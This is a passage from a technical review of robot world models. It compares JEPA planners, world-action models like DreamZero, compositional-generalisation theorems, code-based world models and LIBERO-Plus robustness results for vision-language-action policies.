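Other JEPAs start from pretrained encoders. DINO-WM (2025) keeps the image encoder DINOv2 unchanged and trains only the predictor, so the embeddings can't collapse. V-JEPA 2 starts from representations learned on a large amount of video. Its developers then trained it on 62 hours of robot data, after which it could plan manipulation tasks without further training (Ye, Ge and colleagues, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026). *WorldScape Policy 2.0* (2026) cites the action-conditioned version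 of V-JEPA 2 as evidence that limited robot data can be enough for planning towards a goal image.

To plan, the robot needs a picture of the finished task. The encoder turns the picture into a goal embedding z_g, and the cost of a plan with H steps is the distance that would remain at the end:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

One of the test environments, Push-T, is a simulation in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the embedding has only two numbers and that they are the block's position in centimetres. (The 192 real numbers have no such tidy meaning, and the block's angle matters as well.) The block is at (0, 0), and the goal picture shows it at (10, 4). The planner draws three random sequences of pushes, and the predictor estimates where each would leave the block:

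| Candidate | Predicted end position | Cost if the goal is (10, 4) | Cost if the goal is (2, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1) | 10 | 74 |
| B | (6, 4) | 16 | 80 |
| C | (2, −3) | 113 | 1 |

For the first goal, A and B are the best candidates. The planner averages their actions, draws new candidates around that average and scores them again. After several rounds of this procedure, called the cross-entropy method, most candidates are close to a good plan. The arm then carries out the pushes, but the block may stick and stop at (9, 3). The camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again with one centimetre left to cover in each direction. Planning, acting and replanning from the real result is called model-predictive control (MPC), and it limits how far prediction errors can build up.

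The last column shows why advocates expect this design to transfer. Changing the goal picture to one of the block at (2, −4) makes C the best candidate. The predicted positions stay the same, so the model doesn't need retraining.

In the real Push-T tests, the planner draws 300 sequences per round, keeps the best 30 and runs up to 30 rounds, so it may consider up to 9,000 sequences for one plan. Each sequence has five steps of five motor commands. The agent carries out all 25 commands before it plans again, many more than the first few actions LeCun had in mind. If the block slips after the third command, the agent still carries out the other 22 as planned. The search takes less than a second, and Maes and colleagues measured planning up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM.

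LeWorldModel succeeded more often than DINO-WM on Push-T, slightly less often on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, and less often in a simple navigation task with two rooms. These results are not evidence about distribution shift, because the researchers took each starting state and its goal from the same recorded attempt, with the goal only a little later in the recording. This guaranteed that the goal was reachable and kept it within the training data.

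A planner can also exploit mistakes in its model. Choosing the best of 9,000 predicted outcomes favours predictions that are too optimistic. If the model wrongly predicts that an odd push, absent from the demonstrations, will send the block straight to the goal, the search is likely to find that push. The remedy is to train on many kinds of action, including bad ones. A world model has an advantage over a policy here, because it can learn what clumsy actions do without learning to imitate them. Maes and colleagues require only that the data cover the environment's dynamics well enough, not that the recorded behaviour be good. They also acknowledge that planning still works only over short horizons.

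### Reading actions off a predicted future

World-action models (WAMs) avoid the search. In simplified notation, a WAM splits its task into two factors:

p(O, A | o, ℓ) = p(O | o, ℓ) × p(A | O, o)

where O is the future images, A the actions, o what the robot observes now and ℓ the instruction. The first factor is a video prediction. Given this table and the instruction "push the block into the corner", it describes what the camera will probably see over the next second or two. The second factor is inverse dynamics, which recovers the motor commands that would produce those images. If the predicted frames show the gripper moving three centimetres to the right, the matching action is the command that moves it three centimetres to the right.

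The second factor is the same for every task, so "one rule serves many goals" still applies to it. The first factor depends on the task. It describes how a scene usually develops when a robot or a person follows the instruction, and it doesn't compare different actions. A planner that uses LeWorldModel can predict the result of a bad push and reject it, whereas a WAM normally predicts one future and acts on it, which is closer to LeCun's Mode-1 than to his Mode-2. Success with one design is therefore little evidence that the other works.

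A WAM learns from two losses at once, which Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, combine as

L = L_act + λ L_vid

L_act is the flow-matching loss for actions, and L_vid is the same kind of loss for compressed future frames. λ is the weight on L_vid. If λ is zero, the model is not trained to predict the future and trains as an ordinary policy.

DreamZero, the model that Ye and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, generates video and actions together. It is built on a video generator with 14 billion parameters and works in chunks of 1.6 seconds, each with 48 actions for the two-armed robot in the main tests. After the robot carries out a chunk, real camera images replace the generated ones in the model's memory, so a mistake in one predicted clip doesn't carry over into the next. The first version took about 5.7 seconds to compute each 1.6-second chunk.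 After heavy optimisation, DreamZero computes one in 150 milliseconds, or about seven per second, but it needs two of NVIDIA's high-end GB200 chips, while some VLAs exceed 20 per second on consumer hardware.

Most of the computation goes into the video, so some developers leave it out when the robot acts. Zhou and colleagues call a model that generates the future while acting an *explicit WAM*, and a model that predicts the future only in training a *latent WAM*. Suppose that turning noise into actions takes K steps. An explicit WAM updates the video at each step and costs

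K × C_vid + K × C_act

where C_vid is the cost of one pass over the future video and C_act the cost of one action step. A latent WAM processes only the current image, once, so it costs

C_cur + K × C_act

In a hypothetical example where K is 10, a video pass takes 20 units of compute, a pass over the current image takes 5 and an action step takes 1, the explicit model needs 210 units per chunk and the latent model needs 15.

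Whether a latent or an explicit WAM is better depends on why prediction helps. Learning to predict may give the network better internal features, in which case a latent WAM keeps the benefit with less computation. Or the network may need a predicted future to guide its actions, in which case leaving it out makes them worse. Zhou and colleagues' controlled tests favour the second explanation, since their latent WAM matched the explicit one on familiar tasks but fell behind under distribution shift.

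### Plentiful video and scarce robot actions

The available data also provide a practical argument for prediction. Videos of people cooking, cleaning and carrying things are abundant, but recordings that pair camera images with a robot's motor commands are scarce because somebody has to operate a robot to make them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, treat this imbalance as the starting point for WAMs. A VLA starts with a network that has learned from images and text to recognize and name things, whereas a WAM starts with one that has learned from video how scenes change. The WAM then needs the scarcer robot data mainly to connect those changes to motor commands.

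The combined loss allows training on data with and without recorded actions, since a video without them can still be used to compute L_vid, though not L_act. LeCun similarly argues for learning by observation because he considers trial and error in the real world expensive and dangerous. Wang and colleagues trained their model on about 6,400 hours of robot recordings and video filmed from people's viewpoint.

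Ye and colleagues tested how much action-free video adds. They recorded 12 minutes of people doing nine tasks absent from DreamZero's training. After further training that included this video, DreamZero's average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video from a different robot, it rose to 55.4%. These gains are large for so little data, but they are uncertain. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so if the scores are independent, each gain is less than one and a half times its own standard error. Because the video showed the same tasks as the test, the experiment supports the claim that a robot can learn a task partly by watching it, but doesn't show that general video prepares a robot for tasks it hasn't been shown.

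### The "zero-shot" claim

The strongest claims for WAMs come from the same February 2026 paper, and its figures come from the model's developers. A "zero-shot" policy performs a task without any demonstrations of it. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. The recordings covered varied, useful activity rather than many repetitions of a few tasks. They then tested the robot in new places with new objects. They also trained a separate version for a single-arm robot on DROID, a public dataset.

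| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, tasks in the training data (progress) | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, tasks absent from it (progress) | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Single-arm robot, instructions with new verbs (progress) | 49% | 33% |
| Single-arm robot, same tests (completed tasks) | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The VLAs were GR00T N1.6 and π0.5. The versions in the table had already trained on other robot data, and for the two-armed robot they then trained on the same 500 hours as DreamZero. VLAs without that earlier training scored close to zero. The tasks absent from training included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. DreamZero averaged 85.7% progress on the hat task. Ye and colleagues count a task as new if it needs a different motion or type of object, so folding socks is new to a robot that has folded only shirts.

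Most scores in the table measure progress, which gives credit for part of a task. The VLAs often earned some credit by reaching for an object regardless of the instruction. The gap in completed tasks, a stricter measure, is much less certain. With 40 attempts per model, 22.5% is nine completed tasks and 12.5% is five. The progress scores for the two-armed robot come from 80 attempts per set of tasks and are better evidence that DreamZero was ahead.

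It is less clear that DreamZero's advantage comes from predicting the future. DreamZero started from a video generator and kept predicting video during its robot training, while the vision-language-action models (VLAs) did neither, so either difference could explain the result. Ye and colleagues do rule out size as a simple explanation. In a smaller experiment on easy pick-and-place tasks, VLAs enlarged to match DreamZero still made 0% progress, while DreamZero made 50%. But VLAs elsewhere routinely pick things up, so the ones tested may have been weak baselines. The developers attribute the VLAs' failure to needing repeated demonstrations and learning little from such varied data.

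In the same paper, most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video, which the robot then followed closely. A smaller version with 5 billion parameters produced more faulty videos and made 21% progress, compared with 50% for the larger one. A WAM of this kind can therefore be only about as reliable as its video generator under new lighting or an unfamiliar layout. Mei and colleagues report that video models still produce scenes that break the laws of physics, with objects that appear, vanish or change shape.

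### Whether to predict the whole picture

A model that predicts full video also has to predict details that don't matter to the task. A block that covers 40 × 40 pixels of a 224 × 224 image takes up about 3% of the picture. A curtain blowing in the background may contribute more to the loss than the block does, in which case the network uses much of its capacity to predict the curtain. Modern generators reduce this problem by compressing each frame before they predict it, but the compressed frame still has to contain enough detail to restore the whole picture, including the curtain.

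JEPAs predict embeddings rather than pixels. When the encoder and predictor train together, as in LeWorldModel, training encourages the encoder to leave out unpredictable movement, such as a curtain's, because it raises the loss. DINO-WM benefits less because its encoder is fixed and continues to represent the same details.

One test by Maes and colleagues supports the reply. They altered scenes partway through and measured how far LeWorldModel's predictions differed from what followed. When an object jumped to a random place, the error rose sharply in all three environments they tested. When an object suddenly changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. The model was more sensitive to a physical change than to a visual one, which suits a robot that has to cope with new lighting. However, a change of colour is a mild disturbance, and they didn't test whether the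 robot could still complete its tasks afterwards.

A small embedding can also lose information the robot needs. In the cube task, the researchers trained a second network to read physical quantities from the embeddings. It recovered the gripper's position almost perfectly, but its estimates of the gripper's rotation had a correlation of only 0.21 with the true values, compared with 0.92 for DINO-WM's much larger representation. A gripper at the wrong angle can miss the cube. I think the main weakness of the JEPA reply is that training favours what is easy to predict, which is not always what the task requires.

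Prediction is also difficult when an action has several possible outcomes. LeCun's 2022 proposal includes an extra variable for these cases, but LeWorldModel's predictor has no such variable and predicts one embedding for each action. If a push may tip a block either left or right, the model learns to predict the average of the two outcomes' embeddings, just as a policy trained with squared error averages two detours around a mug. A video generator trained with flow matching can at least show the block falling one way or the other.

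## The view that generalisation needs separable mechanisms

A network trained on demonstrations with a cube and a bowl can fit them all in two ways. It can learn one rule for how a cube slides and another for how a bowl slides, and apply each rule wherever that object appears. Or it can learn a single function of the whole scene, in which the cube's motion depends on where the bowl usually stood during training. Both solutions may predict the recorded futures equally well, so the prediction loss doesn't distinguish them, and more recordings of the same kind may not either. Some researchers therefore argue that a model will handle new combinations reliably only if it represents objects, and the rules they follow, as separate, reusable parts.

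Ejaz and Bareinboim's impossibility result implies that generalisation requires a further assumption, such as separability.

### What an additive rule settles

Suppose a tray 1 cm thick sits on a table. With a cube on the tray, the highest point is 3 cm above the table, and with an upturned bowl instead, it is 4 cm. Let x be 1 if the cube is on the tray and 0 otherwise, let y be 1 if the bowl is on the tray and 0 otherwise, and let f be the height of the highest point above the table. Nobody has measured f with both objects on the tray.

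| | No bowl (y = 0) | Bowl (y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No cube (x = 0) | 1 | 4 |
| Cube (x = 1) | 3 | ? |

A function is additive if each input makes its own contribution, so that f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). The missing value then follows from the other three:

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 3 + 4 − 1 = 6

A height of 6 is right if someone puts the cube on top of the bowl, but if the two stand side by side, the height is 4. The formula 1 + 2x + 3y + cxy fits all three measurements for any value of c, and it predicts 6 + c for the missing one. Repeating the same measurements, however many times, would not determine c. If the numbers were kilograms on a scale, the answer would have to be 6, because the data would be the same but we would know that weights add.

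The saving grows with the number of factors. In the earlier example of 500 cube-and-bowl scenes, an additive function has only 23 unknown numbers, so the 23 scenes that change one factor at a time determine its values for all the others. If any two factors can interact, the function has 176 unknowns. The 100 scenes that show every pair of values are then too few to determine the function, even though the remaining scenes contain no new pairs.

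### Theorems about pictures

A real model has a harder task than filling in the table, because nobody tells it which part of an image is x and which is y. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove that a network can sometimes find the parts and recombine them. They train an encoder together with a decoder, which restores the image from the encoder's numbers z. The decoder has to be additive,

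f(z) = Σ_B f^(B)(z_B)

where each block z_B describes one object and f^(B) draws only that object. Under the theorem's conditions, each learned block corresponds to one real object, and the decoder draws the correct image for every combination of familiar values, including those absent from training.

The conditions are demanding. The real images must be sums of this kind, and the model must reconstruct the training images perfectly. The relation between positions and pixels must be one-to-one, which fails if a scene contains two identical cubes, because swapping them leaves the image unchanged. The relation must also be sufficiently curved, because a linear one would let the network blend two objects' coordinates without losing accuracy. The training data must form one connected region in which each factor can vary a little while the others stay fixed. The factors may be correlated, but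 this condition fails if a cube position always occurs with the same bowl position.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated images of two balls that move up and down. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half. An additive decoder and an ordinary decoder both reconstructed the training images well, but only the additive one could produce images with both balls high. On these unseen arrangements, the additive model's learned coordinates had an average rank correlation of about 0.90 with the balls' real heights, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary model.

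A robot has to interpret new combinations from its camera images, and its encoder may misinterpret a combination that its decoder could draw correctly. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady et al., 2023) therefore supplements its assumptions about the decoder's structure with a requirement that the encoder and decoder remain consistent with each other on recombined scenes. In practice, a developer can mix the learned parts of several images, decode the mixture and train the encoder to recover the same parts. The paper's experiments, too, use synthetic images.

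Additive pictures leave out shadows, reflections and one object hiding another. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, replace additivity with a weaker principle, that parts of one thing interact in more complex ways than parts of different things. A car can move without altering the street, but its front half can't move without its back half. They measure the complexity of an interaction by an order n. If n is 0, no pixel depends on two objects at once. If n is 1, two objects can affect the same pixel, but their contributions simply add. If n is 2, the effect of one object on a pixel can itself depend on the other object. For two objects with one number each, an image value then has the form

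f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y) + cxy

This includes the unknown c from the tray again, but the restricted form lets us learn it. Suppose x and y can also take values between 0 and 1, and the formula is 1 + 2x + 3y + cxy. At x = y = 0.5, the additive rule predicts 3.5. If the measured value is 4, c must be 2, and f(1, 1) is 8. If the formula holds everywhere, measurements from a region where both factors vary a little are enough to determine the interaction everywhere.

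Brady and colleagues prove that, for n up to 2, a model with interactions of at most order n between its parts can separate the objects and recombine them. They too assume a smooth, invertible relation between objects and images and a connected training region, along with a technical condition that keeps the effects of different objects distinguishable. The result for new combinations also requires the model's own limit on interactions to hold outside the training data. Their experiments check only whether the model separates objects in familiar kinds of scene, so they don't test the result for new combinations.

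The theorems don't require a particular architecture, because they restrict the function that a network computes, and different networks can compute the same function. Brady and colleagues trained a general transformer with penalties for unnecessary capacity and for pixels that draw on several parts at once. A score for how far each pixel depends on a single part rose from 57% to 95% on simple images of shapes, and from 55% to 84% on images with reflections. A more rigid model that draws each object separately scored 95% on the images with reflections, but it couldn't reproduce the reflections, so it scored higher partly because it missed an interaction.

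### Theorems about motion

A robot also needs separable rules for what happens next. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, state a condition under which a scene can be new as a whole but familiar to every rule that applies to it. Let z_k be one factor of the state, such as the position of the block. Its next value is

z_{k,t+1} = T_{k,r}(u_{k,t})

where u_{k,t} contains only the few state and action variables that affect this factor, and r is the regime, such as free motion, contact or grasping.

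For example, suppose an arm and a block can each be at any of 100 positions, and the arm can move in eight directions. There are 80,000 combinations of arm position, block position and direction. As long as the arm doesn't touch the block, its next position depends only on its current position and direction, which makes 800 cases. The block stays where it is, which adds another 100. A model that has learned these 900 cases can predict every movement without contact, even if it has seen only a small share of the 80,000 combinations.

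The proposition rests on four assumptions:

- The state contains everything needed to predict the next one, and the dynamics don't change between training and use.
- Training has identified the correct rule for each factor and regime, up to a small error, and the model can tell which regime applies.
- Each rule depends on a small, fixed set of variables.
- In use, the inputs to each rule stay within the range that training covered for that regime.

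If ε_k is the largest error of rule k within its training range, the error for the whole next state is at most

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

If three rules are each wrong by at most 1 mm, the total error after one step is at most about 1.7 mm. Over a longer rollout, small errors can push a rule's inputs outside the range where this bound applies.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on the second assumption. Nam and colleagues present the proposition as an illustration and acknowledge that it doesn't show how to find the rules or the regimes. These are difficult to find from recordings of skilled behaviour. If every demonstration moves the arm straight towards the block, a network can predict the arm's next position from the scene alone and ignore the action it receives. It then fits the recordings well without learning what the action does.

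The proposition narrows the dispute with the coverage view, because under both views the training data must cover the test. But covering each rule's inputs takes far fewer recordings than covering whole scenes. A general network trained on varied data could also satisfy the assumptions if it learned the right rules.

### What a capable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt start with an agent that already copes with distribution shifts and work out what it must have learned.

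A robot might have to choose between a firm and a gentle grip for bowls that it can see but not weigh in advance. In its training data, the red bowls are heavy. Colour stops indicating weight if someone repaints all the bowls, but still indicates it if the factory makes more heavy bowls and keeps painting them red. A robot that picks a good grip in both cases must in some way distinguish the cause of the weight from a mere sign of it. An observer could also make heavy bowls gradually more common and note when the robot switches grip. From the switching points under many such changes, the observer could work out the probabilities on which the robot's choices depend.

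Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that matter to its reward. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not making the best possible choice. The learned model becomes exact as regret falls to zero. The theorem assumes that the agent learns which shift has occurred, that the shifts can alter each relevant variable, and that some shifts change the best decision. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the other variables the reward depends on. Choosing a grip for a bowl of fixed weight meets this assumption, but pushing a block towards a goal doesn't, because the push changes the state that determines the reward.

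*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) covers sequences of actions. It considers an agent that can pursue a wide range of multi-stage goals, with a chance of success never far below the best achievable. The environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Under these assumptions, an observer can estimate the probability of each result of each action from the agent's choices alone.

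The method infers probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose the agent will push the block 100 times and can aim for either at most 30 slips or more than 30. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. The observer then varies the threshold until the choice changes. If that happens near 40, the chance of a slip is about 40%. The estimates improve as the agent becomes more competent and handles longer goals. An agent that pursues only one-step goals doesn't have to contain information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases in which the agent can't see the whole state.

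Neither theorem is a reason to prefer world models to VLAs, because both start from how an agent behaves and apply whatever network produces the behaviour. A VLA that met the conditions would contain the same recoverable information as a system with a separate predictor. The theorems also don't guarantee that adding a world model to a robot will make it competent. Today's robot policies are far from the competence the theorems assume, since they often fail even a modest set of unfamiliar tasks.

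The two results also support separability unequally. One recovers a causal model, which consists of separate mechanisms, one for each variable. The 2025 theorem recovers only a table of transition probabilities, with no division into objects. In both cases the observer reconstructs the model, so neither result shows that the network itself stores its knowledge in reusable parts.

### Slots for objects

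Object-centric models have networks designed to represent objects separately. The encoder divides an image among several lists of numbers, called slots, ideally with one object in each. In a common design, the same decoder turns every slot into a small picture and a mask that shows which pixels belong to that slot. Because all slots share one decoder, the model can handle a scene with more objects than usual. A predictor can also apply the same rules to every slot, so what it learns about one cube applies to every cube.

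Ejaz and Bareinboim apply this idea to causes. Their traffic model uses the same braking rule for every car, however many signals and pedestrians affect that car. In simulated scenes, neural networks with this structure outperformed networks without it.

Shared rules are not enough to predict the effect of an intervention. Ejaz and Bareinboim also prove that even complete observations of a scene can fit two models that predict different effects for the same intervention. Suppose pedestrians cross only when the signal shows "walk", and cars brake at the same moment. The drivers may be reacting to the signal or to the pedestrians. If a police officer waves a pedestrian across against the signal, only a model with the right cause correctly predicts whether the cars brake. A robot intervenes whenever it acts, so it needs the causes as well as the division into objects.

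### Laws written as code

A program can express a reusable rule explicitly, and language models can now write such programs from observations. WorldCoder, an early example, produces a single deterministic program for the whole environment. PoE-World, from 2025, combines many small programs, each of which predicts the entire next state. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents OneLife, a system in which each program is a law that predicts only a few details, such as the player's health or the position of one zombie.

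OneLife was tested in Crafter-OO, a survival game in which a player collects wood and stone, makes tools and fights monsters. A language model first explores the game for a single recorded episode, without rewards or goals from the game. It knows in general terms that such games contain enemies and tools, but not the exact rules. For each change in the recording, a language model then writes a law with a precondition and an effect. Under one of these laws, if the player faces stone, has a pickaxe and uses the "do" action, one stone is added to the player's inventory and grass replaces the stone on the map. Since the law doesn't mention the rest of the map, moving the trees can't affect it.

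Some of the laws are wrong or contradict each other, so OneLife gives each law i a weight θ_i. If φ_i(v) is the probability that law i assigns to a value v, the combined probability is proportional to

∏_i φ_i(v)^θ_i

where the product includes only laws that apply to the detail in question. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of moving towards the player and a 20% chance of moving away, and another gives 40% and 60%. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.32 and 0.12, and the combined chance of an approach is 73%. If the second law predicts the recorded movements badly, training can reduce its weight to zero, which restores the 80%.

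Khan and colleagues then gave each model 7 to 11 possible next states, only one of which was true, and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. In the comparison with PoE-World, both methods used the same candidate laws and differed only in how they weighted them.

| Method | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Corrections needed to a predicted state |
|---|---|---|---|
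| Random model | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| PoE-World weighting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife without learned weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the true state always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. OneLife had a better rank than PoE-World's weighting in 16 of 23 scenarios, a clear improvement. The result is still modest in absolute terms, since OneLife put the true state first less than one time in five. Learning the weights helped OneLife recognize the right outcome but not generate it.

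Khan and colleagues also used the model to compare two hand-written plans in each of three tasks, and it ranked the better plan higher every time. For instance, it correctly predicted that a player who makes a pickaxe first will collect three stones and that one who starts mining at once will collect none. Guessing would get all three comparisons right one time in eight, so this is weak evidence by itself. It does show that a model can predict the events that matter to a plan even when it makes too many small errors to reproduce a state exactly. Some of the plans ran for more than 30 steps.

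### Who chooses the parts

Khan and colleagues rebuilt an existing game to give OneLife a structured list of every object and its properties, so the program never has to find the zombie in an image. PoE-World's tests on Atari games likewise relied on separate software to extract the objects, and its developers wrote more than 30 specialised prompts for mechanics they had identified beforehand. The theorems also assume some structure. Lachapelle and colleagues fix how many numbers belong to each object and leave open whether a model could learn this from data. Ejaz and Bareinboim require the researcher to supply the types of object and their possible relations.

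A robot has to make these choices from camera images, and the right choice can depend on the task. A jar and its lid are one object when the robot lifts the jar and two when it unscrews the lid. Towels and spilled water have no obvious parts. Brady and colleagues' principle of dividing a scene where the interactions are simplest is a partial answer, but they have tested it only on images of a few distinct objects.

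The choice of variables within each object also matters. Suppose the arm can touch a block from four sides, push in eight directions and do so at 100 places on the table. If a rule uses the side, the direction and the block's absolute position, there are 3,200 cases to learn. If it uses only the side and the direction, there are 32, and they also cover a block in a new place. On an uneven table, however, the second rule omits position even though it affects how the block moves. Much of the apparent generalisation can therefore come from the designer's prior knowledge of which variables to ignore.

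An advocate might reply that large image models can supply the list of objects, so the system only has to learn the rules. This is plausible for cubes and bowls in good light, but the system also inherits the image model's mistakes. If the image model misses a bowl under a new lamp, a correct rule for bowls doesn't help.

### When objects touch

Contact is the hardest case for the view because it joins rules that were separate until then. Suppose an arm moves a distance a towards a block that is a gap g away. The block moves by

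d = max(0, a − g)

If the gap is 2 cm, a 1 cm movement leaves the block where it is and a 3 cm movement pushes it 1 cm. If there is no gap, a 1 cm movement pushes it 1 cm. From these three cases, an additive rule predicts that a 3 cm movement with no gap will push the block 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 cm, but the correct answer is 3 cm. Allowing a product of the movement and the gap, as Brady and colleagues do for pictures, doesn't give the exact rule either, because the formula has a kink at the moment of contact.

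Dividing the motion into regimes solves this problem. Before contact d is 0, and after contact it is a − g, which is additive. But the model still has to predict when the regime changes, which depends on the arm and the block together. A small error in the estimated gap can make the model apply the wrong regime's rule, which gives the wrong answer even if the model learned that rule perfectly. Nam and colleagues' experiments fit this account, since predictors that received the exact state generally planned well for new free movements but did worse when the new task involved contact.

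Crowded scenes also weaken the assumption that each rule has few inputs. If a block can be at ten positions, a rule for two touching blocks must cover 100 combinations of positions, and a rule for five blocks pressed together must cover 100,000. Friction and weight add more variables. The advantage of separate rules over covering whole scenes shrinks as more objects touch, so the view is more convincing for a sparse table than for a full drawer.

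## How much is lost when layout, lighting or camera changes

A robot policy can work almost normally under new lighting but fail nine out of ten tasks when the camera is moved. A single robustness score would hide this difference, so researchers now measure each kind of change separately. Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO-Plus, because many vision-language-action models (VLAs) have been tested on its altered scenes.

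### Ten thousand altered tasks

The original LIBERO has 40 tasks in four groups of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In one Object task, a simulated arm picks up alphabet soup and puts it in a basket. The leading VLAs complete more than 95% of the 40 tasks, but the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the scenes in seven ways:

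| Factor | What changes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Extra objects of up to 416 kinds, or a new position and angle for the target object | 1,525 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, strength of highlights, shadows on or off | 1,142 |
| Camera | Up to twice the distance, a new position around the scene, or a turn of 2° to 10° | 1,599 |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles at the start | 1,550 |
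| Instruction | Longer, less direct or more roundabout wording | 1,537 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 1,076 |
| Image noise | Blur, fog and distortion | 1,601 |

Under the standard protocol, a policy trains only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and then attempts each of the 10,030 altered tasks once. The "camera" changes apply to the fixed camera that films the table, and LIBERO-Plus doesn't move the wrist camera that many robots also have. When LIBERO-Plus moves the target object, the instruction stays true, so "the bowl next to the cookie box" is still next to the cookie box.

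Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 tasks, ran several models on them and threw out those that all or most of the models solved. The scores are therefore lower than they would be for a random set of changes, though the effect seems small. OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 successor to OpenVLA, succeeded in 77.1% of the layout tasks before the selection and 74.2% after it.

### What the first ten models lost

The next table gives the drop in success rate on the larger set of tasks, in percentage points, compared with ordinary LIBERO. On the ordinary tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time and π0 94.2%.

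| Factor | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 62 | 37.4 | 78.4 |
| Starting pose | 60 | 59.9 | 87.6 |
| Image noise | 40 | 20.4 | 14.8 |
| Layout | 30 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Lighting | 30 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| Instruction | 25 | 15.6 | 33.2 |
| Background | 23 | 4.7 | 15.7 |

Layout and lighting changes look equally harmful on average, but the effect of lighting varies widely between models. Five models, including the two in the table, lost between 6 and 15 points under new lighting, while the other five lost between 27 and 72. Much of the difference comes from the wrist camera. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one lost 27.1 points to lighting and 78.5 to camera changes, compared with 11.3 and 37.4 for the version with one. Fei and colleagues also blacked out the fixed camera's image in three models with a wrist camera, and these still succeeded 43.0%, 43.6% and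 67.3% of the time. When both images were black, success fell almost to zero. Low sensitivity to lighting therefore depends partly on where the cameras are, as well as on what the network has learned.

The layout factor also combines two changes, adding objects to the table and moving the target object. Extra objects barely reduced the performance of five of the ten models, which suggests that these five had learned to focus on the right object. Moving the target object reduced performance much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the objects usually stand.

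Combined changes lowered success rates more than their separate effects would suggest. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 82.1% of the time under new lighting and 71.5% with image noise. If the two effects were independent, it should have succeeded about 58.7% of the time with both, but the actual rate was 54.0%. For a new camera position plus a new background, the expected rate was 49.1% and the actual rate was 37.7%. All 15 pairs of changes had lower success rates than expected under independence, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of them. This matters particularly for lighting, because a real camera also produces a noisier picture in a dim room.

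Fei and colleagues then tested the coverage view by training a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful recordings from altered scenes. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and the gains were mostly larger for the kinds of change the new recordings covered. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success with new starting poses, which the recordings did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The layout score rose from 68.7% to 77.6% with recordings that included extra objects but no displaced targets. The camera result overstates how well the model handles new viewpoints, because the training viewpoints were only 5° away from the test viewpoints.

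### Policies that ignore the instruction

Rewording the instruction did less harm than most other changes, and Fei and colleagues suspected that the models made little use of it. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success hardly changed on the Object tasks and dropped sharply only on the Long tasks. They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, such as butter instead of the soup used in training. Success fell almost to zero because the models usually still picked up the original object. A policy can score well on the Object tasks without using the instruction because the scene alone is enough to identify the task.

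VLAs make at least some use of language. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 99.0% of the Object tasks but only 53.2% of the Goal tasks, so it must have depended on the words in the Goal tasks.

Similar behavior appears on a real robot. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on pairs of tasks, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 cm, with 16 demonstrations of each task. When told to rotate the banana, π0.5 usually found the banana but moved it back instead. Over four such pairs, it scored 95.8% on the trained combinations of object and skill and 38.2% on the swapped ones. Their model, w²VLA, receives the object and the skill through separate channels. It scored 95.1% on the trained combinations and 91.7% on the swapped ones.

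The data did little to make π0.5 separate the skill from the object, as when cube and bowl positions never vary independently. But the model's earlier training didn't prevent the shortcut either, so the same could happen when other large VLAs are adapted with a few demonstrations.

### Why the camera matters more than the lamp

Tsagkas and colleagues also trained w²VLA on ordinary LIBERO and ran it on LIBERO-Plus, beside OTTER, another small model, and published scores for π0.5. These are the losses in points:

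| Model | Success on ordinary LIBERO | Lighting | Layout | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²VLA | 88.6% | 1.6 | 21.3 | 78.8 |
| OTTER | 77.2% | 6.4 | 24.9 | 28.1 |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 0.8 | 10.9 | 24.9 |

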